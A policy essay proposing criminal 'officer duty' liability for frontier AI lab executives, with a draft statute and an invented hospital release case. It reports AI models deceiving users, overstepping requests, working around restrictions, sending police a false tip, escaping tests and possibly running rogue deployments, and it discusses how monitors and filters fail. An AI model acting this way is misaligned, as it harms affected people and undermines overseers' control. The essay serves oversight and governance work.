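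Time is probably the hardest resource to protect, because a lab that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the pause grew to include the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. It is safer to tie a restart to a condition than to a date, because staff who are running late cannot simply skip the condition.

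Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it not to slow down. However, Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and had stopped training on its riskier tasks for several weeks, so the contrast was smaller than it looked. A court comparing the two labs' executives would have to look at what each lab stopped and for how long, because a public announcement is a poor guide to either.

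### Who can stop a release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its main expected advantage over GPT-6 Astra was in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it had failed on the behaviour that mattered most for its intended use.

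This is good evidence that safety tests at OpenAI can stop a launch, and under an officer duty it would count in favor of whoever made the decision. It is weaker evidence that the process would work under more pressure. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it had a new flagship to sell. Cancelling a model would be much harder for a lab that had fallen six months behind its rivals.

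An officer should settle the release procedure in advance. The lab needs to write down which test results stop a release, who can stop one when the results are unclear, and who can overrule that person. Anyone who overrules them should have to record their reasons. OpenAI's safety and security committee already has the power to halt a release, but it can use that power only if staff report bad results to it in time.

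Shelving a model does not end the risk, because staff may keep using it. Jain said development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A director would want to know whether GPT-6.1 Astra had passed that evaluation and, if so, what the later tests found that the evaluation had missed.

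### A false tip to the police

The next step is handling information about incidents. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that a lab can be slow to detect or report an incident even if it eventually responds well.

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

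Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about it until then. They found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had passed it to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though the 81 days between the tip and Anthropic's call are closer to three months.

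Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this incident and several others in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted sensitive forms, some of them on government websites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the summer's cybersecurity incidents. That fairly describes the harm done, but an officer should also consider the harm that nearly happened. The police, not Anthropic's own controls, kept the false tip away from investigators. If a detective had believed it, the police might have wasted days or questioned an innocent person.

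Once Anthropic knew about the incidents, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It also began changing how it trains Claude, notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

A court would therefore concentrate on the 81 days, and an officer would need to know when staff first noticed the tip. If they found it in early October, Anthropic was slow to detect the problem but quick to report it. If they found it in August, somebody delayed reporting it, and the officer should find out who and why. SB 53's reporting deadline would be little help, because a false tip that hurt nobody almost certainly falls outside the Act's definition of a critical safety incident. The lab would therefore need its own deadline for telling outsiders what its models had done to them.

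She should also ask whether the lab is looking for incidents in the right places. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Those runs were the obvious place to start, but the false tip came from an ordinary web-browsing task. The lab should therefore review other kinds of tasks too, just as a sensible warehouse manager would check every aisle after forklifts nearly hit people in one.

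### What employees can tell the board

Incident reports usually pass through several managers before reaching the top, and each manager has a reason to soften a warning about their own team. SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel, which gives officers another source. The channel's quarterly reports may be the only safety information a board receives that the project's managers have not edited.

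A lab that did only what SB 53 requires could still get some warnings late and miss others. An urgent warning could wait three months, so an officer should arrange for serious concerns to reach at least one outside director within days. The Act's channel is also only for employees who handle catastrophic risks, so a contractor, or an engineer at an outside testing firm, could know that a safeguard was off and have no right to use the channel.

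An empty report can also mislead. If staff at a lab with thousands of employees raise no concerns for a year, they may have nothing to report, or they may not trust the reporting channel. A director can find out which by asking for an anonymous survey or talking to engineers without their managers present.

An officer who receives a report has to act on it. Suppose three engineers write that managers cut the testing of a new model from four weeks to one. The engineers might be wrong about what the tests needed, but the chief executive should still have someone from outside the project examine the complaint before the release and tell the board what they found. Some executives might discourage staff from reporting because a prosecutor could use an ignored report against them, so a law that relied on these reporting channels would also have to punish retaliation.

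### Whether the lab followed its framework

The fifth step requires a process for complying with the law, which in California includes following the lab's own framework. The lab's leaders first have to know which rules apply to which model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under laws such as the EU's AI Act, and uses legal thresholds for computing power. The older *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks. It doesn't use those thresholds and sometimes defines catastrophic risk differently, so a model could come under one document and not the other.

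The rules also change. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company reviews its risk reports. To check whether Anthropic kept a promise in June, a director would need the version of the rules in force then. She should also ask who proposed each change and how close the lab was to the old threshold at the time.

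A lab could do much of this verification with a simple register. For each promise in the framework, the register would list the executive responsible, a link to evidence that staff kept the promise, and the date someone from another team last examined that evidence. If the lab has promised to test each model for knowledge of biological weapons before release, the entry should link to dated results for that model.

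Even a good register cannot show whether the evidence is convincing, so someone with enough expertise also has to read the reports. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its safety policy, and a register would have recorded the February 2026 report as a commitment met. But METR (2026) reviewed that report's section on automated research and found that its conclusion was not adequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

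### Checks by managers, directors and outsiders

Anthropic's August risk report also disclosed a verification failure. The company uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been off for eleven months in exchanges with contractors, and that Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had reached in February.

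If anyone had asked during those months whether Anthropic had such filters, the truthful answer would have been yes. To find the gap, somebody had to list every route by which people reach the models and check that the filter worked on each one. This is a job for managers, who know the systems and can check them every day.

But managers and their staff also have deadlines. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. An executive could test for this by having a second team re-examine a random sample of the dismissed warnings without seeing the first reviewers' conclusions.

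Executives also have to verify what suppliers do. All four intrusions that Anthropic had found by September happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Axios attributes the tests' open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. British regulators fined Carlos Abarca of TSB for a similar lapse in overseeing a supplier. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that a test environment is sealed before every evaluation. Its own staff should check some of those environments too, because a partner could misunderstand the arrangement again.

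The board sees much less than managers do, and managers usually choose what it sees. The board should therefore choose some of the evidence itself. Twice a year, it could pick one recent release and have an auditor who reports only to the directors trace each safety claim back to the test behind it. This would take little of the directors' time, and staff would not know in advance which release the board would pick.

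The value of an outside check depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. A director who cited this review as verification would be relying on experts who had read only the company's own account.

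METR had better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Lorica notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

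This access let METR compare Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. The public version of the August report put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private report's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was consistent with 1.97, but most readers would have assumed that the speed-up was further below two.

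In Anthropic's defence, the private report also judged that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. The understatement was about how fast research was moving and whether Anthropic had reached its early warning threshold, both of which a board would need to know to prepare.

Anthropic told METR that its extensive redactions to the assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the hazard worse. The redactions are also convenient for the company, because outsiders cannot judge its conduct without the evidence. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. It also published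 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The redactions matter less for an officer duty than for public debate, because directors can ask for the full version and a law could require the lab to give it to a regulator in confidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

### Work as done by AI agents

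At Ports of Auckland, "work as done" meant what crews did around cranes at night. In a frontier lab, AI agents increasingly do the work. One advantage is that agents leave a written record of most of what they do, which no port has for its night shift. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for the intrusions it reported.

Verification also depends on resources. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so labs use automated monitors. If a monitor raised one false alarm for every 10,000 transcripts, it would produce about 48,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take one person about 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. If the lab assigned one person and wanted an answer in a month, that person would have to dismiss warnings unread.

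The monitor needs checking too. Staff can insert transcripts of known misconduct and count how many it catches, and read a random sample of the transcripts it passed as harmless. OpenAI says it has introduced universal monitoring for its internal use of Astra and similar models, including their written reasoning. A director can check whether the monitoring is universal by having an auditor compare the list of agents that ran last week with the list of agents the monitor covered.

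A model's review of its own lab's risk assessment might well find mistakes, but an officer should not count it as independent verification. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

Agents can also depart from what was intended without breaking any rule. Most people told to practise on random websites would know not to invent evidence about a murder, even if their instructions didn't mention forms. Because written procedures for people rely on this common sense, procedures for agents have to spell out more, and an officer should expect them to leave something out. Anthropic attributes most of its October cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. An officer should therefore ask what agents do when they are stuck, just as a safety manager would ask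 what crews do when they are behind schedule.

A lab's officer would have to verify both how AI agents do their assigned work and that they are not doing work nobody assigned. Ports do not have this second problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This does not mean that any had done so.

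### Whether records help the prosecution

Almost every check described here produces documents, and a cautious lawyer might, with some reason, tell executives to keep fewer. The American securities regulator used Timothy Brown's own presentations about SolarWinds' weak security in its case against him. WorkSafe, by contrast, lost its case against the Whakaari directors for lack of evidence about what each had done. Anthropic's more candid private risk report is the sort of document a plaintiff would want. If such candour led to a conviction, the next private report might be more confident and less useful to the directors who read it.

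The officer duty reduces the incentive to avoid keeping records, because ignorance is no defence. Records mostly hurt an officer who read a warning and did nothing, and they may be the best defence for one who acted. An officer could answer most of a prosecutor's questions with a note showing that she learned of a backlog in March, stopped training in April and had an outsider check the repairs in May.

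Officers still have some incentive not to keep records, since prosecutors must prove what the officer failed to do. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would let a court assume that missing records were unfavourable to the lab. That is reasonable when somebody sues a company for money, but in a criminal trial it would come close to making the officer prove her innocence. A better rule would require the lab to record release decisions and serious incidents, and make its officers responsible for ensuring that it does.

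Legislators could also bar prosecutors from using a near-miss report against the person who promptly filed it, while letting courts consider what executives did after reading it. This would protect an engineer who admitted leaving a test connected to the internet, but not a chief executive who ignored the admission. But in the United States, lawyers for the families suing OpenAI can also demand internal documents, so a rule limited to criminal trials would not reassure many engineers. Extending the rule to civil cases would make it harder for injured people to prove that a lab had been careless.

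## A draft duty, tested on one release decision

American lawmakers have proposed prison terms over frontier AI, but mostly for people who defy a ban or a government order. No one appears to have published a proposal to apply the workplace officer duty to lab executives.

### Proposals that would reach individuals

By 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the harshest bill, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. Anyone who tried to evade either could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear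 weapons.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower and has support from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed it on 23 July, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who wilfully violated such an order or wilfully directed someone else to could face ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation.

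Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in late August one member was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September, with new language on containing models. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

A chief executive would commit this crime if she told staff to keep training a model after the government had ordered a stop. She would not commit it by never asking to see test results, because the government would not issue an order until it had found the danger itself.

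A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, comes closer to the officer duty. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have each developer name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework, but it proposes penalties only for the developer. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced a bill in 2024 that combined civil and criminal liability with a permit system. California's vetoed SB 1047 required only a signature from executives, and Slabe's proposed crime does not cover them.

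### A draft based on the workplace Acts

The following draft is original. It adapts the Australian and New Zealand officer duty to frontier labs.

1. A company that develops frontier models must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that developing, testing, using and releasing them does not put people's health or safety, or other people's computer systems, at risk. Any company in the same group that can decide whether to train or release a model owes the same duty.
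2. Each officer must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets this duty. Officers are directors, people who take part in decisions affecting all or a substantial part of the business, and anyone with the power to approve or stop the training or release of a frontier model.
3. An officer must show the care, diligence and skill that a reasonable officer would exercise in the same position and circumstances.
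4. Due diligence includes taking reasonable steps to:
   - keep up to date with the hazards of frontier models, including incidents at other labs;
   - understand what the company's models can do, who uses them and how they could cause serious harm;
   - ensure that the company has, and uses, enough staff, computing power and time for tests and safeguards;
   - ensure that incident reports and warnings reach someone who can act on them, and that this person responds in time;
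   - ensure that the company has, and follows, a process for meeting its legal duties and keeping the promises in its safety framework;
   - verify all of this with evidence that does not come only from the people who run the project.
5. An officer who breaches the duty commits an offence and can be fined. The maximum fine is higher if the breach exposes anyone to a risk of death or serious harm. An officer who is reckless about that risk can go to prison for up to five years. A court can also ban a convicted officer from running a frontier lab for up to ten years.
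6. The prosecution does not have to prove that anybody suffered harm or that the company committed an offence.
7. Nobody may insure an officer against a fine or repay one. An insurer or the company may pay the officer's legal costs.
8. The regulator may inspect the company, test its models, interview its staff and demand its records. The company must record release decisions and serious incidents. Prosecutors may not use answers that an officer had to give against that officer.
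9. A court may treat an approved code of practice as evidence of what was reasonable. Following a code is not a complete defence.
10. The duty applies to officers wherever they live, if the company develops frontier models in the country or offers them there.

### Who owes the duty, and how demanding it is

The draft defines an officer more broadly than workplace law does, so that the term clearly covers members of a safety committee who can halt a release. It also leaves out the exemption for volunteers. A simpler law would make one named executive responsible, much as ARI suggests. That person would be easier to prosecute, but the other directors would have less reason to ask questions, and the company might name someone with little real authority.

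A lab might respond to the wider definition by taking vetoes away from its safety staff, so that fewer people owed the duty. But the chief executive would still owe it, and if she had removed the only vetoes over a release, she would find it harder to show that warnings reached someone who could act on them.

The company duty covers all of the lab's work, not just its most powerful model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for this approach because some dangers, such as an insider sabotaging safety systems, depend little on any one model's properties. A legislature that wants to act quickly could instead attach the officer duty to existing rules, such as the Californian and European ones summarised for lab staff in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). In California, though, the duty would then be only as strong as the lab's own framework.

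The FRONTIER Act would instead judge a lab's precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $10 billion. The lab's precautions would pass that test even if it declined to buy a $100 million safeguard that could halve the expected loss. The draft duty would require the lab to buy the safeguard, because its cost is small compared with the $5 billion reduction in expected loss.

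Executives will object that carelessness should not be a crime when experts disagree about the hazards. The draft reserves prison for recklessness and keeps the burden of proof on the prosecution. Requiring wilfulness, as the FRONTIER Act's criminal penalty does, would let an executive protect herself by not finding out about the hazards. The draft also lets officers rely on experts, though Safe Work Australia says this reliance must be reasonable, based for example on the adviser's skills and training.

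The draft keeps its list of steps open because new hazards may require steps nobody has thought of yet. Directors would probably prefer a closed list, like the one in the New Zealand Parliament's 2026 bill.

New Zealand's maximum fine of NZ$600,000 would hardly trouble a founder with billions in shares. Legislators could link fines to wealth, but shares in a private lab are hard to value. A ban from running a lab would probably worry a founder more, although one who kept enough votes might still influence the company. Anyone whose wishes the directors usually follow should therefore count as running the lab.

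### If a catastrophe left nobody to prosecute

An executive can breach the draft duty even if nobody is hurt. Industrial manslaughter laws apply only after a death, and that approach would deter very little carelessness about rare disasters. Suppose a careless release has one chance in 1,000 of causing a catastrophe. If the crime required a catastrophe, the executive would face at most one chance in 1,000 of conviction, and none if the catastrophe destroyed the courts. If exposing people to the risk were enough, and the regulator caught and convicted one careless executive in ten, the chance of conviction would be at least 100 times as high.

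People often ignore a small chance of disaster and still prepare for an inspection next month. A fine might therefore influence an executive who isn't afraid of a catastrophe, though it may not if the executive has thought carefully about the danger and accepted it.

Almost every release also exposes somebody to some risk. The prosecution would have to prove that the officer took too little care and that this exposed people to a real risk of serious harm. It would often fail to prove the risk when experts still dispute the hazard. The least serious offence would matter most in those cases, because a prosecutor could use it to convict a director who never looked at a test result, without having to prove what the model might have done.

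This only works if someone inspects labs before an accident, and Downes and Jeha knew of no Australian investigation of an officer that had started with such an inspection. A trial takes months or years, so it can't stop a dangerous release. A regulator would need a separate power to order a halt, like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

### Evidence and insurance

Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy inside labs makes it hard to check safety claims or establish liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that this secrecy justifies strict liability, because victims cannot prove carelessness when only the lab holds the evidence. The draft addresses the secrecy by giving the regulator access to the lab.

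Private inspectors are the main alternative. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But if a catastrophe followed, victims could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

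ARI would start with government examiners, modelled partly on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. It might later let private verifiers do some of the work, but would withdraw the verifiers' legal protection once the system depended on them. The draft also relies on government examiners, because a regulator without its own experts could not judge a private verifier's work or explain a lab's failings to a court. Those experts would be hard to hire because labs can pay them far more.

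Labs will worry about leaks, and executives will worry about incriminating themselves. ARI proposes keeping sensitive filings confidential and never imposing a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. In the United States, officers have a right against self-incrimination but companies do not, so the draft separates company records from an officer's compelled answers.

The ban on insuring fines follows the one in most of Australia. Legislators could instead allow insurance and hope that insurers would charge careless executives more, but prosecutions would be too rare for insurers to estimate the risk. Executives may demand higher pay to make up for the ban. That would cost the lab money without weakening the deterrent, because careful executives would get the same rise and lose none of it to fines.

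### Should following a code protect an officer?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits by people harmed when customers misused their models.

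Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and wants several private bodies to compete and try different methods. Labs would have a strong reason to join, but they might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, though victims would still bear the loss if a certifier missed something.

New Zealand's safe harbour protects companies from the regulator, while Ball's safe harbour would protect them from certain private lawsuits. A certified lab's chief executive could therefore still be prosecuted under an officer duty, although a jury might hesitate to convict so soon after the lab was certified.

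ARI takes the opposite view and would give developers no immunity, safe harbour or presumption in their favour for passing an examination. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) likewise argues, about another proposal, that liability without a blanket safe harbour would give a lab's other obligations consequences. Anthropic opposed, and OpenAI supported, an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers who published safety reports. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called such a shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Fortune, 2026).

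Under the draft, following a code counts as evidence of due diligence but is not a complete defence, because codes for AI would go out of date quickly. An executive who followed every line could still worry about liability, though she would rarely have much to fear unless she had learned of a danger that the code missed and done nothing about it. If legislators wanted to offer more certainty, they could make following the code a complete defence that expires after six months unless the regulator renews it, and that excludes dangers the lab already knew about.

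### Executives and labs abroad

A federal law would directly reach most leaders of the large American labs, because they live and work in the United States. A California law might not survive, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk. The Act would leave general laws in place, so a state duty on the officers of every hazardous business would be more likely to survive than one written only for AI.

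Britain or Australia could apply the duty to any lab that sells its models there, but convicting an American executive would be difficult. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and American law has no equivalent offence. A government could require each lab to appoint a local officer instead, but that person might have no say over releases and would make a convenient scapegoat. The government would do better to set conditions for market access, such as requiring the lab's chief executive to accept the regulator's authority.

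If a small country did this, labs might withhold their models from it. A large country faces less risk, because a lab that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe the duty if it wanted to keep its customers there. Sanders and Casar would use treaties and export controls to deal with development abroad. Those could also support an officer duty, but governments would take years to agree on them, and developers outside the agreement would gain an advantage in the meantime.

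Some people would also turn down jobs at labs. Prominent directors resigned when New Zealand introduced the officer duty, and the British regime for bankers raised concerns about recruitment, but neither shows what AI executives would do. The worst outcome would be for careful directors to leave and careless ones to stay. Outside directors have the most reason to leave, because they know least about what happens inside the lab. To keep them, a lab could give them test results, direct access to safety staff and enough time to use both.

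### An invented case: six weeks of testing cut to two

The lab, people and numbers in this case are invented. A lab has built a model that can carry out long tasks on customers' computers, and 40 hospitals plan to use it to manage beds and staff. In its safety framework, the lab promises not to release such a model unless tests show, with 95% confidence, that it bypasses its restrictions in fewer than 1% of tasks.

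The safety team asks for six weeks, enough time for 600 tests. A rival is about to launch, so the chief executive allows two weeks, enough for 200. The team warns her in writing that 200 tests cannot show what the framework requires. The tests find no failures, but a model that failed 1.5% of the time would pass all 200 about one time in twenty. To keep its promise, the lab would need about 300 tests without a failure, which would take three weeks.

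Meanwhile, staff have logged eleven incidents. In five, the model bypassed a network restriction because it could not finish a task otherwise. The chief executive sees all eleven. She lets the head of product choose which ones to show the board, and he picks three, none from those five. He labels them "selected incidents" in his paper to the board. He also signs a checklist saying the lab has followed its framework.

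The chair of the board's safety committee is a part-time director, and his committee can halt any release. He reads a two-page summary, asks no questions and approves the release.

The hospitals run 20,000 tasks in the first month, and nobody gets hurt. But the safety team finishes the other 400 tests and finds six failures, a rate of 1% across all 600. At that rate, the model would have got round its restrictions in about 200 of the hospitals' tasks. The regulator hears about this and investigates.

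| Step | Chief executive | Chair of the safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up to date | Met: she attended a briefing on escapes at other labs | Met: he attended the same briefing |
| Understanding the hazards | Met: she knew how hospitals would use the model and that it sometimes got round restrictions | Doubtful: he knew about the hospitals but never asked how the model behaved when it got stuck |
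| Resources | Failed: she allowed too little time to meet the framework, only because of a rival's launch | Doubtful: nobody told him about the six-week request, but he never asked whether the team had had enough time |
| Incident information | Failed: she let the person with most to gain from the launch decide what the board saw | Failed: the word "selected" told him there were more incidents, and he did not ask for them |
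| Compliance | Failed: she knew from the team's warning that the lab would break its framework | Probably failed: he relied on a checklist signed by the head of product |
| Verification | Failed: she had no independent check of the checklist, which she had reason to know was wrong | Failed: he saw no test results and spoke to nobody on the safety team |

The chief executive would probably be guilty of the middle offence. She took less care than a reasonable officer would have, and the later tests help show that she exposed patients to a real risk. A prosecutor might also charge her with recklessness, because the safety team had warned her and she knew about the five incidents. Her best defence would be that she honestly believed the risk was small after 200 tests without a failure.

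She might not have had to allow all six weeks. If she had allowed three, and the first 300 tests had found no failures, the lab would have kept its promise on testing, but she would still have needed a good explanation for the five incidents.

The chair would probably be guilty of at least the bottom offence. To convict him of the middle one, the prosecution would have to show that his failure helped expose patients to the risk. That seems possible, since one conversation with the safety team would have revealed the problem and his committee could have halted the release. But a court would expect less of a part-time director than of the chief executive, and the chair could say that she kept the most important facts from him.

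The result changes if the board paper describes all eleven incidents and the chair approves the release anyway. The chief executive is no longer at fault for withholding reports, but she is still at fault for cutting the tests. The chair is in a much worse position because he read about a model that gets round network restrictions and, without asking a question, let hospitals use it. He could easily be guilty of the middle offence and perhaps of recklessness. If he had halted the release until the team finished its tests, he would probably have committed no offence.

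This gives a director a small incentive to prefer a short board paper. The draft reduces the incentive by also making it an offence not to ask, but cannot remove it, because knowingly ignoring a danger deserves a heavier penalty than failing to ask about it.

In another variation on the original facts, the lab still releases the model after two weeks, but only as a chat assistant with no access to customers' computers until the team has run all 600 tests. The team finds the six failures before any hospital gives the model control of anything, and the lab delays the full version to fix them. The chief executive has allowed enough time for testing before the dangerous use and has kept the promise in the framework. She and the chair could still be guilty of the bottom offence over the eight incidents that the board never saw, but neither has exposed a patient to the model's failures.
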